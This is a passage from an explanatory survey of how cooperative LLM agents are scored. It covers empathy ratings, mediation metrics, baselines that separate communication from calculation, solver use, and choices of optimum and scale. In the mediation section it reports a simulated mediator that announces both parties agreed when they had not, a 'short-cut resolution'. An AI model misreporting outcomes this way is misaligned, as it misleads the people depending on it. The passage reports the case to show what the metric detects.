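where $V$ is the number of faults, $n$ is the number of segments, $G$ is the most points lost in any segment, and $P$ is a penalty for sending too few messages. (Scores below 0 count as 0.) If an agent commits five faults in ten segments and loses 3 points in its worst segment, it scores 5 − 0.4 − 2.4 = 2.2, provided it has sent enough messages. With the same number of faults but only 1 point lost in the worst segment, it would score 3.8. One bad moment therefore matters more than several minor ones, which seems a plausible model of how people remember a partner.

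The ratings can distinguish agents that earn almost the same number of points. As the first player in the kitchen, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen2.5-72B all averaged between 135 and 137 points, but their empathy ratings ranged from 2.27 to 2.67. The contrast is clearer for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers trained with and without a reward for these qualities. The table shows its results as the first player in the house.

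| Version | Steps (fewer is better) | Helpfulness | Trustfulness | Empathy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 84.5 | 1.22 | 2.58 | 2.50 |
| Trained for efficiency only | 58.4 | 1.00 | 2.58 | 2.45 |
| Trained for both | 71.6 | 1.43 | 3.03 | 3.33 |

The version trained only for efficiency is easily the best when judged by steps alone, but it almost stopped communicating. Its empathy rating in the second player's role was 1.41, compared with 3.02 for the version trained for both.

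Some of this gap comes from the scoring formula. An agent loses points on all three qualities if it sends messages in fewer than 15% of its steps, and an agent that sends none loses 2 points on each. Every gap between the two trained versions is smaller than 2 points, so the penalty for silence could account for the whole difference. Walker penalized agents for talking, whereas *CollabBench* penalizes them for not talking, and both penalties depend on a number the designer picked.

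A study with 15 people gives better evidence that the silence mattered, because their ratings didn't come from a formula that deducted points for silence. Each participant played with all three versions and rated them on a questionnaire. They gave the version trained for both much higher ratings on all three qualities, and described the version trained only for efficiency as efficient but cold. The sample is small, and most participants were young men.

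The researchers also compared the LLM's ratings with human ratings of games in the house, using five types of partner and five tasks. The table shows the rank correlations for several possible judges.

| Judge | Helpfulness | Trustfulness | Empathy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

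The smallest judge matched people as well as DeepSeek-V3.1 did on empathy but did much worse on helpfulness, probably because empathy often shows in an agent's wording, whereas a judge has to follow the game to know whether an action helped. The correlations for DeepSeek-V3.1 are reasonably high, but they come from few games. A rank correlation also shows only that the judge puts games in a similar order to people, not that a score of 3 means the same to both.

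DeepSeek-V3.1 plays the partner, judges the agent and is one of the agents under test, so it could favour its own style. The results show no consistent sign of this. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated GPT-5.2 above itself on every quality in the house, but rated itself higher on most of them in the kitchen. The judge also reads the agent's private reasoning, which a human partner would never see, so an agent might earn points for considerate thoughts that it doesn't act on.

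### Mediation without a best answer

In these games, researchers can at least count steps or soups. In a legal dispute, the parties often disagree about what counts as a fair result, so nobody can write down a utility function and compute the optimum. Wei and colleagues built their benchmark for this situation by having LLMs rewrite 972 real cases from Chinese books on mediation as dialogues. To test a mediator, they have LLMs play the parties and allow at most 20 turns.

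One LLM judges the outcome. It answers a multiple-choice question about whether the situation has got worse, stayed the same, improved or reached an explicit resolution, and the benchmark averages several of its answers. Another LLM, Qwen2.5-14B, labels each party's attitude on a four-step scale:

| State | The party's attitude |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Denies any responsibility or problem |
| 1 | Admits some facts but won't take full responsibility |
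| 2 | Accepts mediation and argues about details |
| 3 | Explicitly accepts the resolution |

Wei and colleagues then calculate the average change in attitude, which they call the *mean attribute difference* (MAD):

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{P_k}\sum_{j=1}^{P_k}\left(a_j^{\text{final}} - a_j^{\text{initial}}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases, $P_k$ is the number of parties in case $k$, and $a_j$ is the state of party $j$.

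One case shows why Wei and colleagues wanted this measure. Mr Li's cats attacked Mrs Qiu's dog, and when she kicked them, they bit her. She wanted him to pay her medical costs. In one simulated mediation, both parties explicitly accepted that he would pay part of them, which took 14 turns and had a MAD of 3. In another, the mediator announced that both had agreed to compromise while Mr Li was still prepared to take only partial responsibility and Mrs Qiu was still asking for fair payment. This mediation took 12 turns and had a MAD of 1.5. The outcome judge gave both mediations full marks, so a score that subtracted points for each turn would have ranked the second higher. Wei and colleagues call the second a *short-cut resolution*.

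The measure can also change the ranking of mediators. The mediator that Wei and colleagues trained on their own data resolved 91% of cases and had a MAD of 0.99. An untrained Qwen2.5-7B, which received feedback from another AI on its strategy, resolved 77% but had a MAD of 1.09, the highest in the comparison. Wei and colleagues note that their training reward contained no explicit signal about the parties' attitudes.

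The researchers validated the attitude labels against the majority vote of eight people with expertise in psychology. Qwen2.5-14B scored 84.3 out of 100 (the paper's text gives 82.3) on macro-F1, which gives every label equal weight. That is good agreement, but the score fell to 74.6 when the researchers added one worked example to the instructions. A judge that sensitive to its instructions may do less well on a different kind of dispute.

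Eight experienced mediators also judged whether the simulated disputes had been resolved, and pairs of them agreed 87% of the time. MAD's correlation with their verdicts was 0.74. The rank correlation was 0.58, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Wei and colleagues take the 0.74 as evidence that MAD reflects high-quality mediation, but the mediators were judging whether the disputes were resolved, not whether the parties had understood each other or been treated fairly.

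MAD doesn't measure fair treatment either, because it rewards any movement towards acceptance, whatever caused it. If a mediator wore Mrs Qiu down until she agreed to pay all her own medical bills, and Mr Li happily accepted, both parties would move from 0 to 3 and the mediation would get the highest possible score.

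## Does a low score mean poor communication or poor calculation?

An agent can learn everything it needs from a conversation and still make a bad decision. Suppose the organisers in the game with Ana, Ben and Cy read out every cell they can see. Agent 1 now knows the whole table, but it fills the papers greedily. It gives Ana paper 1 because 90 is the highest fit, then gives Cy paper 2, which leaves Ben with paper 3. The total is 170, the same as agent 1 would have scored by saying nothing. Comparing 170 with the optimum of 225 doesn't show whether the agents failed to share the right facts or failed to use them.

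Improving an agent requires knowing which problem caused its low score. Asking better questions won't help an agent that can't solve the problem even with all the facts, and adding a solver won't help if the agent has the wrong facts. Researchers have therefore tried to remove one difficulty at a time and measure how much the score rises.

### Finishing a human conversation

Lin and colleagues removed much of the communication problem by letting people do most of the talking. In *prompted self-play*, GPT-3 received the opening part of a real human dialogue and then played all the roles until the game ended. It took over at the halfway point, at the three-quarter point, or just before the final proposal. In the last case, it had to make the proposal immediately, with the same information as the person who had made the real one.

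| Task | Human pairs, share of the maximum | GPT-3 continuing their dialogues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | About 90% | Did better with more of the human dialogue, but stayed well below people |
| Assignment | About 90% | Failed from all three starting points |
| Mediation | Close to 100% | Beat a random proposal from all three, but did no better with more dialogue |

In Planning, GPT-3 could evidently use some of what the people had said, so it probably struggled in ordinary self-play partly because it hadn't obtained this information itself. But it still fell short when only the final proposal was left and there was nothing more to ask. Lin and colleagues conclude that it struggled to pick the best option. They saw the same weakness in other dialogues, where a user asked to visit a museum and GPT-3 sometimes searched for museums, then proposed an itinerary containing only the search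 results.

Assignment is harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of combining the values that the players had discussed into a matching. But in the printed human game where the players gambled on the last three papers, they had settled everything else before the final proposal. A model that took over at that point would have had very little to calculate, but it would have had to keep track of the fact that the players had considered moving Joseph and then changed their minds. Keeping track of a conversation is a separate skill from asking good questions or solving an optimisation problem, and prompted self-play doesn't separate it from either.

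The starting points also don't form a complete scale from no human help to full human help. When GPT-3 continued a human dialogue, Lin and colleagues told it to finish once the dialogue came within 25 words of the length of the human one. They didn't impose this limit in ordinary self-play, so its scores can't serve as the starting point with 0% human dialogue.

These results are now dated, but Lin and colleagues also suggested that future models could use a tool for the optimisation, and later researchers tested this.

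### Merging the information and adding a solver

Wang and colleagues ran 180 games, 60 in each of three settings. In *numerical menus*, two agents design a meal for two guests. Each agent sees about half the ingredients (between 40% and 60%) and one guest's score for every dish. If $c_j$ is the two guests' combined score for dish $j$, $A$ lists the ingredients that each dish needs, and $b$ lists the amounts available, the best menu is the solution to

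$$\max_{x} \; c^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax \le b, \quad x_j \in \{0, 1\}$$

where $x_j$ is 1 if dish $j$ is on the menu. *Semantic menus* replace the guests' scores with partial descriptions in words, such as a guest's allergies and favourite cuisine, from which the agents have to guess the scores. In *task allocation*, a leader and two workers divide up ten tasks. Each knows its own time and other private resources, and each sees only a part of the shared resources, which they have to add together. Only the leader can make the final decision.

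In each round, every agent estimates the true state of the world from what it has seen and heard, plans a proposal, decides whether to accept its partner's proposal, and writes a message if it doesn't accept. Wang and colleagues tested seven LLMs this way for up to six rounds, with the models' internal thinking switched off.

They then addressed the two difficulties separately. To remove the need for communication, they used a centralised baseline, in which a single agent gets the merged information and decides in one round. To reduce the need for calculation, they gave agents a solver and a calculator. The solver finds the best decision for the state of the world that the agent has estimated, so if the estimate is wrong, it will return a bad plan without warning. The calculator checks whether a plan is possible and reports what is missing.

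This gives four scores for each model. The table shows them for numerical menus, as a percentage of the optimum.

| Model | Dialogue | Dialogue with tools | Merged information | Merged information with tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 96 | 90 | 97 | 98 |
| GLM-4.7 | 92 | 87 | 96 | 97 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88 | 96 | 97 | 98 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 35 | 25 | 90 | 95 |
| Qwen3-30B | 29 | 29 | 92 | 98 |
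| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 36 | 95 | 99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 | 19 | 11 | 91 |

GPT-4.1-mini is the clearest case of a communication problem. It scores 12 in dialogue but 95 when it gets the merged information, so it can clearly design a good menu once it knows what the guests like and what is in the kitchen. Qwen3-32B scores only 11 even with all the information, then 91 when it also has the tools. This points to a problem with calculation. (Only 13% of its menus without tools were valid, and an invalid menu scores zero, so small mistakes were costly.)

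Wang and colleagues also compared the agents' beliefs about ingredients with the actual amounts. On numerical menus, GPT-4.1-mini overestimated the amount of 56% of the ingredients, the highest rate of the seven models. An agent that relies on ingredients that aren't there will propose dishes that nobody can cook. Across the models, when the rate of overestimates was 10 percentage points higher, the gap between the centralised baseline and dialogue was about 6 points larger. But these overestimates explained only about 8% of the variation in the gap, and GPT-5.1 overestimated 36% of ingredients and still scored 96. Overestimating an ingredient does no harm if the menu uses little of it.

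### The answer depends on the order

The number of points a model seems to lose to poor communication depends on whether it has tools. Without them, Qwen3-32B scores 5 in dialogue and 11 when the information is merged, and the 6-point gap makes communication look like a minor problem. Tools raise its dialogue score to 19, and merging the information then raises it to 91, a gain of 72 points.

| Model | Total gain | Merge information, then add tools | Add tools, then merge information |
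| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87 | 83 from information, 5 from tools | 23 from tools, 64 from information |
| Qwen3-32B | 86 | 6 from information, 80 from tools | 14 from tools, 72 from information |

(The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

GPT-4.1-mini's main problem is a lack of accurate information, whichever order the subtraction is done in. Qwen3-32B is poor at both communication and calculation, and either weakness is enough to ruin most of its menus, so the order determines which one looks like the main problem. Suppose an agent has adequate information in 20% of games and calculates correctly in 20%, independently of each other. It would succeed in 4%. Fixing either weakness alone would raise this only to 20%, while fixing both would raise it to 100%. There is no single number for the share of the failure due to communication in such a case.

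Task allocation shows a similar pattern. When agents had the tools, larger errors in their estimates of the shared resources went with lower scores (a correlation of −0.25). Without the tools, the relationship wasn't statistically significant, probably because accurate information makes less difference when an agent is going to miscalculate anyway.

### When talking beats knowing everything

The subtraction can even give a negative result, which, taken literally, would mean that the model's communication was better than perfect. In task allocation without tools, GPT-4.1-mini scored 50 in dialogue and 41 with merged information. With tools, it scored 68 and 45. The gap without tools is small enough to be due to chance, but the gap with tools is about three times its standard error.

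Wang and colleagues' explanation, based on the transcripts, is that discussion gave agents a chance to catch mistakes as well as share facts. In one game, a single agent with all the information worked out that three kitchen jobs would take agent 0 seven hours when it had only six. It marked the plan as not OK but still assigned all three jobs to agent 0 in its final answer. When three agents discussed the same game, agent 0 rejected a proposal that exceeded its own limits, and the leader noticed that another proposal overloaded agent 1.

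To measure this effect, the researchers added an *oracle baseline*, in which the agents hold the usual discussion but all start with the merged information. They ran it for four models on task allocation.

| Model | Tools | Dialogue | Merged information, one agent | Merged information and discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 80 | 92 | 96 |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | 76 | 93 | 99 |
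| DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 53 | 80 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 81 | 89 | 94 |
| GLM-4.7 | No | 60 | 59 | 80 |
| GLM-4.7 | Yes | 64 | 63 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | No | 50 | 41 | 55 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Yes | 68 | 45 | 96 |

The oracle baseline in the last column is a better comparison for the dialogue score than the centralised baseline, because the agents hold a discussion in both cases and only the information differs. For GLM-4.7 without tools, split information appears to do no harm when the dialogue score is compared with the centralised baseline (59 against 60), but the loss is 19 points when it is compared with the oracle baseline.

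Having all the information raises GPT-4.1-mini's score in discussion by only 5 points without tools, but by 28 points with them. Its main obstacle here is therefore calculation, whereas on numerical menus it was communication. Whether a model is limited more by communication or by calculation depends on the task.

The oracle baseline's advantage over the centralised agent could come from repeated attempts rather than from discussion. The centralised agent makes one attempt, while the oracle condition gives three agents up to six rounds to correct errors. A single agent that checked its own plan six times might do just as well, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

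### Ignoring the solver

A solver removes the calculation problem only if the agents use its answer. GPT-5.1 scored 76 in task allocation with the tools and 80 without them, a difference within the margin of error. Wang and colleagues compared the solver's plan in the last round with the plan the agents submitted.

| Model | Setting | Score of the solver's plan | Score of the submitted plan | Exact matches |
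| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | Numerical menus | 94 | 93 | 86% |
| GPT-5.1 | Task allocation | 97 | 76 | 0% |
| GLM-4.7 | Numerical menus | 94 | 90 | 71% |
| GLM-4.7 | Task allocation | 78 | 64 | 12% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Numerical menus | 42 | 25 | 28% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Task allocation | 59 | 53 | 22% |

GPT-5.1 never submitted the solver's exact plan in task allocation. It tried to do the calculation itself and ended up with something worse.

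The solver works from the agents' own estimates, so the score of its plan shows how good a decision the agents could have made with what they believed by the end. GPT-5.1's estimates were good enough for a score of 97, so missing or mistaken information accounts for only about 3 of the 24 points it lost. It lost the other 21 by departing from the solver's plan. Comparing its dialogue score with the centralised baseline, both with tools, would have suggested that communication accounted for 17 points (93 − 76). Qwen3-Next-80B's low score on menus, however, comes mostly from its estimates, from which even the solver could get only 42.

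One transcript suggests why agents turn down a good plan. The three agents could see 63, 74 and 204 units of ingredients, 341 in total, and the solver's plan was feasible with that amount. The instructions had told the agents to add their amounts together, but the two workers took the small amounts they could see as the limit for the whole team and judged the plan impossible. The leader could see much more but gave in to their concern, and the team ended up with an invalid plan. Agents playing the same game without tools also failed to work out the total, but they settled on a small plan that stayed within the tightest limit.

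Wang and colleagues call this a "skepticism trap". It is hard to classify as either poor communication or poor calculation. The agents had told each other the relevant numbers, and adding 63, 74 and 204 is easy, but they misunderstood what the numbers referred to.

### Checking what the messages contained

Reading the agents' messages can reveal causes of failure that comparing final scores can't. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the data for 30 computing tasks, such as finding a maximum or sorting a list, among 2 to 100 LLM agents. They then checked the logs of 301 runs for causes of failure. In 37% of runs, an agent submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others, in one case after contacting 28 of 100 agents. In 30%, the agents submitted different answers. In 29%, the logs showed that the agents had received all the data but still computed the wrong answer,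 such as 619 instead of 620. A run could have more than one of these faults. About half the runs in this sample succeeded, a higher rate than any of the three models averaged on the full benchmark, so the percentages may not be typical.

Liu and colleagues also compared teams with a single agent that had all the data. For GPT-OSS-120B, the success rate on the hardest tasks fell from 80% for one agent to 41% for a pair, which suggests that splitting the data was a serious problem. The comparison is less clear for large teams, because the total data grows with the number of agents. On the easiest tasks, with the data for 100 agents, a single agent succeeded 20% of the time and the team 10%. Liu and colleagues describe this as losing half of the single agent's performance, but the single agent was already 80 percentage points short of a perfect score without having to communicate, and the team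 scored only 10 points lower.

In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) divide the problem into three parts: whether the kind of message agents send can carry the necessary information, whether they choose the right evidence to send, and whether the recipient uses it correctly. They test these parts on small artificial tasks where a program can calculate the exact probability of each answer.

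In one task, an agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered and another knows which type arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent can only say that there is a 50% chance of a match. Exchanging these probabilities gets them nowhere, even though both are correct, whereas exchanging the types settles the question at once. Chu and Shen define the information lost as

$$\Delta_P = R^*(P^*) - R^*(U)$$

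where $R^*(P^*)$ is the lowest error that a perfect reasoner could achieve from exact probability reports and $R^*(U)$ is the lowest it could achieve from all the evidence. (They measure error by log loss, which penalises giving a low probability to what turns out to be true.) This subtraction does isolate communication, because it assumes perfect calculation on both sides. In a related task, the formula predicted how much worse Qwen3.5-27B would do with probability reports than with full information to within 0.02 units of log loss in nine versions. It was less accurate for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, which made more errors of its own.

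Exchanging proposals has a similar weakness. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) describes two perfect reasoners who see different parts of a puzzle and tell each other only which of two actions they currently prefer. In a three-round example, they settle on the wrong action a quarter of the time. If they exchange exact probabilities instead, they always choose the right one. In this puzzle, unlike the one with the connectors, each probability is detailed enough for the other player to work out the information behind it.

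To test whether agents choose the right evidence, Chu and Shen gave one agent an error code and another a manual with the correct response to each code. With room for only 64 tokens of messages, the agent with the manual couldn't send every entry separately. The Qwen models answered 74 of 100 questions correctly when that agent sent as many entries as would fit, and all 100 when the other agent first told it the code. Having the other agent write first didn't help Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, because it left the code out of its message in 32 of 50 games.

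Choosing what to say can require calculation. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) showed two players different positions from the same chess game and asked which came first. Captured pieces never return, so the players can usually answer in a few words by saying how many pieces are left. Of the five models in the main test, only Gemini 2.5 Pro found this strategy. The others tended to list apparently random parts of the board. They sent poor messages because they hadn't worked out what information would settle the question, and a solver that helped only with the final decision would not have improved those messages.

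### What switching off thinking changes

Wang and colleagues disabled internal thinking, the private reasoning that many recent LLMs do before they answer, to make the comparison fair in reasoning effort and token use. The models could still reason in their visible output, as the instructions asked them to at each step, but their scores don't measure the best they could do.

Chu and Shen give a small example of how limiting a model's reasoning can affect its score. They sent Qwen3.5-27B a compressed but complete manual with 1,024 entries. With up to 4,096 reasoning tokens, the model found the right entry in 22 of 25 games. With up to 32,768 tokens and the same message, it found the right entry in all 25. The difference is only three games, but it is in the expected direction. A low score with complete information can therefore reflect a limit on reasoning tokens rather than on what the model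 can calculate.

Thinking can also change how much a model gains from dialogue. Eisenstein and colleagues gave each player a fixed total of 128 tokens for messages and divided it over 2 to 16 turns. In principle, players should never do worse with more turns, since they could simply send their two-turn messages in smaller pieces. On questions about two pictures, one visible to each player, Gemini 2.5 Pro had these success rates:

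| | 2 turns | 16 turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking off | 53.2% | 59.3% |
| Thinking on | 61.5% | 58.8% |

The model gained about 6 points from the longer exchange without thinking, but dropped slightly with thinking, which could be chance. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that thinking and dialogue may sometimes play similar roles. If that holds in Wang and colleagues' games, switching thinking on would help the single agent in the centralised baseline most, because it has only one attempt. Results like GPT-4.1-mini's, where agents do better by talking than a single agent does with all the information, might then become rarer. This is only a guess, since answering questions about pictures is very different from dividing up tasks under resource limits.

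Thinking didn't make the models good at conversation. In the games where one player describes a picture and the other must find it, every model did worse when allowed more turns, mainly because it stopped too early. In one of these games, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its sixteen allowed turns on average. Eisenstein and colleagues saw similar trends in newer Gemini Flash models.

All seven models in Wang and colleagues' test date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do in late 2026. The three strongest already scored between 88 and 96 on numerical menus, which left little room for improvement there. Small models' progress on HiddenBench suggests that the weaker scores are probably out of date too. But a higher dialogue score from a newer model wouldn't show whether it had become better at communicating or at calculating. To find out, researchers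 would have to rerun the centralised and oracle baselines with the same model and thinking allowance, and score the solver's plan separately from the one the agents submit.

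## Which best decision should agents be compared with?

A solver can find the best decision only after a designer has decided what it should maximise and what information it may use. Wang and colleagues give their solver the true state of the world, including facts that no agent can see. For DialOp's Assignment game, Lin and colleagues use only the two players' combined knowledge. The same conversation can get a perfect score under one choice and a mediocre score under another.

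### Pooled knowledge or the full truth

Suppose that in the game with Ana, Ben and Cy, neither organiser can see Ana's fit for paper 2, which is really 10 instead of 80. The organisers tell each other everything else and count the unseen cell as 50. Their best plan is then Ana on paper 2, Ben on paper 1 and Cy on paper 3, which they expect to be worth 195 but is actually worth 155. If agent 1 had said nothing and chosen alone, it would have picked a matching worth 170, which happens to be the highest possible total.

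| Players | Expected value on pooled knowledge | Actual value | Score against pooled knowledge | Score against the full truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organisers who share everything | 195 | 155 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Agent 1 alone | 170 | 170 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The organisers communicated perfectly but were unlucky. Luck evens out over many games, because the program draws fits evenly between 0 and 100 and 50 is the right guess on average, so organisers who share everything will eventually beat agent 1. But their average score against the full truth will still be below 1, and a reader who doesn't know this may blame the conversation for the difference.

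A third possible standard takes into account how much the agents can say. With $s$ for the true state, $O_1, \dots, O_n$ for what the agents see and $R(s,d)$ for the reward, the three optima are

$$\text{full truth:} \quad \max_d R(s,d)$$

$$\text{pooled knowledge:} \quad \max_d \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,d) \mid O_1, \dots, O_n\right]$$

$$\text{limited talk:} \quad \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,d_\pi)\right]$$

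Here $\pi$ is a complete set of rules for what each agent says and decides within the limit, and $d_\pi$ is the resulting decision. Averaged over many games, the optimum is highest when it is computed from the full truth and lowest when talk is limited, because a perfect reasoner never does worse on average by knowing more.

Limiting how much the user and assistant can talk can greatly lower the best achievable score. Suppose an assistant must choose one of eight restaurants for a user who likes only one of them. The right restaurant is worth 100 points and the others nothing. The user knows which one is right but may answer only two yes-or-no questions. Two answers can narrow eight restaurants to two, so even the best possible assistant has to guess between them and averages 50 points. The optimum would be 100 points if it were computed from the full truth or from the pooled knowledge of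 the user and assistant.

### A perfect score that nobody can reach

In two of Wang and colleagues' three settings, the agents' observations together cover everything, so pooled knowledge and the full truth give the same optimum. Pooled knowledge and the full truth differ in the third setting, semantic menus, where each agent reads a partial description of the guests that includes each part of a guest's profile with a fixed probability. For food allergies, the two agents' probabilities are 0.7 and 0.8. If the draws are independent, neither agent knows about a given guest's allergies 6% of the time, ethical and religious requirements 20% of the time, and health goals 30% of the time.

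Even with a complete profile, the agents would have to guess how each guest rates each dish. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with every available description may still not reach the full reward.

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 92 on semantic menus with merged information, the highest of any model. Some of the missing 8 points may be unattainable, but nobody knows how many, because the researchers didn't compute the optimum on pooled knowledge. That would require a rule for how likely a guest with a given description is to enjoy each dish. In the meantime, the merged-information score is a useful substitute. In dialogue, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 78, which is 22 points below the full-truth optimum but only 14 below its score with all the descriptions.

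DialOp's Planning game also uses a standard based on the user's exact weights, which the players don't know at the start. But they can compensate, because the user sees an exact score for every itinerary the assistant proposes.

### What an agent could expect after ten questions

In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) tested a program that comes close to the limited-talk standard. A simulated user has a hidden weight for each of eight film attributes. The program asks ten questions, each comparing two films the user has seen, and then recommends one of 40 films the user hasn't seen. It keeps a probability distribution over the weights, updates it after each answer, and asks the question whose answer it expects to be most informative.

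Ten questions with three possible answers each (yes, no or no preference) allow 59,049 patterns of answers, but the weights have 100 million possible combinations, so the program can't work them out exactly. On a scale where 0 is the user's favourite unseen film and a random choice averages about 0.5, the program's recommendations averaged 0.071, or roughly three places below the favourite. An LLM that the researchers trained to imitate the program averaged 0.10. This is 0.10 worse than a recommender that knew the exact weights, but only 0.03 worse than the program.

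The program isn't strictly optimal. It evaluates each question by the next answer alone, without planning further questions or accounting for how the answer will affect the recommendation. It may ask about a weight that makes no difference to which film comes first, so a better questioner could outperform it.

An exact standard is easier to calculate when the agent doesn't choose the questions. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds. The assistant learns about the user's preferences from earlier rounds, and probability theory determines how it should update its beliefs.

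For two agents who choose what to tell each other, the calculation is much harder. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that no algorithm can find the best policies for every Dec-POMDP with two or more agents in polynomial time. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) finds that its own complexity results still apply when agents can communicate directly. These are worst-case results for general models. A dialogue in which the world stays fixed may be easier, but agents that talk in ordinary language have an enormous number of possible messages.

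*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical compromise. Five assistants with private calendars must schedule a series of meetings while disrupting existing plans as little as possible. A solver that sees every calendar finds the least disruptive schedule. The researchers also run simple programs that have the same private information as the LLMs. In one program, participants tell the organiser how disruptive each time slot would be, and the organiser picks the slot with the least total disruption. In another, they exchange only the status of proposed slots. Neither program shows the best result possible with limited communication, but an LLM that does worse than such a program clearly had room to improve.

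### How the scale changes the score

An agent's score depends on which outcome is set to 0 as well as which is set to 1. *On Load Shedding in Complex Event Processing* (2013), a paper on which data an overloaded computer system should discard, gives standard definitions of how far a decision falls short. The *absolute* gap is 1 minus the share of the optimum, and the *relative* gap is 1 minus the position between worst and best. The relative gap equals the absolute gap multiplied by $u_{\text{best}} / (u_{\text{best}} - u_{\text{worst}})$. In the original reviewer game this factor is 225/155, or about 1.45, so agent 1's solo choice has an absolute gap of 24% and a relative gap of 35%.

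The share of the optimum has a serious weakness. If the designer added 1,000 points to every matching, the organisers would face the same problem, but agent 1's share would rise from 0.76 to 0.96. Its position between worst and best would stay at 0.65.

A decision's position between the worst and the best depends on the worst decision, which no sensible agent would make. In the invented city with the jazz cellar and the palace, the itinerary with the three most attractive sites scores 0.75. Adding a site so remote and unpleasant that the worst itinerary fell from −3 points to −51 would raise that score to 0.95. On this scale, a game where the best and worst decisions are 2 points apart also counts as much in the average as one where they are 200 points apart.

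A designer can instead give a random proposal a score of 0:

$$\text{improvement over chance} = \frac{u - u_{\text{random}}}{u_{\text{best}} - u_{\text{random}}}$$

| What scores 0 | Agent 1's score for a matching worth 170 |
| --- | --- |
| A matching worth nothing | 0.76 |
| The worst matching | 0.65 |
| An average random matching | 0.21 |

Lin and colleagues report that GPT-3's proposals in Planning were often only slightly better than random. The random level on their graphs gives readers the same information as a chance-corrected score.

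### What a broken rule should cost

Scoring impossible decisions as zero can change which model ranks first. Wang and colleagues also calculated a more lenient score. When a menu uses more ingredients than the kitchen has, a program removes dishes until the kitchen has enough for the rest. The score is the value of the remaining dishes, as a share of the optimum, multiplied by the proportion of dishes that remain. If four of five dishes remain and are worth 80% of the optimum, the menu scores 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, instead of 0.

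| Semantic menus, dialogue without tools | GPT-5.1 | GLM-4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid menus | 60% | 95% |
| Score with zero for invalid menus | 56 | 65 |
| Score with partial credit | 80 | 67 |

GPT-5.1's valid menus averaged 93% of the optimum and GLM-4.7's 68% (calculated by dividing the strict score by the share of valid menus). GPT-5.1 planned better dinners but often ran out of ingredients. Partial credit makes sense if a cook would drop a dish, although it credits the agents with a repair that a program made. Partial credit would make less sense for a trip where one missed connection ruins the rest.

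Leaving failures out of the score can be worse than either method. *CalBench*'s basic measure of extra cost covers only the meetings the agents scheduled, so a missed meeting adds nothing, even if scheduling it would have disrupted someone's calendar. When commitments varied in importance, Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest extra cost of seven models but also the second-lowest proportion of meetings scheduled, at 77%. Zou and colleagues therefore also calculate an adjusted cost, which penalises an agent for each missed meeting by the difference between its cost in the worst complete schedule and in the best one. They describe this as an upper bound, so it may penalise failure too heavily.

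### One happy user and one unhappy user

When a decision affects several people, someone has to choose how to combine their utilities. DialOp's Mediation game adds up the travellers' scores, and Wang and colleagues add up the guests' scores. Suppose a mediator can choose among these three plans for two users, and the worst possible plan gives a total of 0.

| Plan | User 1 | User 2 | Total | Score | Worse-off user |
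| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 | 10 | 100 | 1.00 | 10 |
| B | 48 | 47 | 95 | 0.95 | 47 |
| C | 45 | 45 | 90 | 0.90 | 45 |

The benchmark ranks plan A above plan B, even though plan A gives user 2 almost nothing. A mediator that proposed plan B, which treats the users almost equally, would lose 5 points.

Using the sum can reasonably be defended when the users make many decisions together and each is equally likely to get the better result. Both can then expect 50 points per decision from plans like A and only 47.5 from plans like B. This argument fails if the same person gets the worse result every time, or if the users make only one decision.

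Adding utilities also assumes that a point means the same for everyone. If the designer had measured user 1's satisfaction on a scale half as long, plan A would total 55 and plan B 71, so plan B would be the best decision under the benchmark. In Mediation, the program draws the weight on price at random from 1 to 20. If one traveller's weight is 18 and the other's is 2, the same saving counts nine times as much for the first, and maximizing the sum will usually favour saving that traveller money.

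Designers have several alternatives to the sum:

- They can rank plans by the *worse-off user*, which puts B first. But this rule would also prefer a plan that gives both users 48 to one that gives them 90 and 47.
- They can require *Pareto efficiency*, which means that no other plan makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. This rules out C, because both users do better under B, but it can't choose between A and B.
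- They can require *freedom from envy*, which means that nobody would rather have what someone else received. This works for dividing up belongings. It is less useful for a menu that everyone shares, or for flights from different cities that the travellers couldn't swap.

*CalBench* keeps the total cost and reports fairness separately. It calculates each agent's extra cost above what the solver's schedule assigned to that agent, then measures how far this is from the group's average. This detects unevenness that the agents introduce, but not unevenness in the solver's schedule. If the cheapest schedule makes one person move every appointment and the agents copy it, nobody has any extra cost and the result counts as perfectly fair.

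### A fair reference for negotiators

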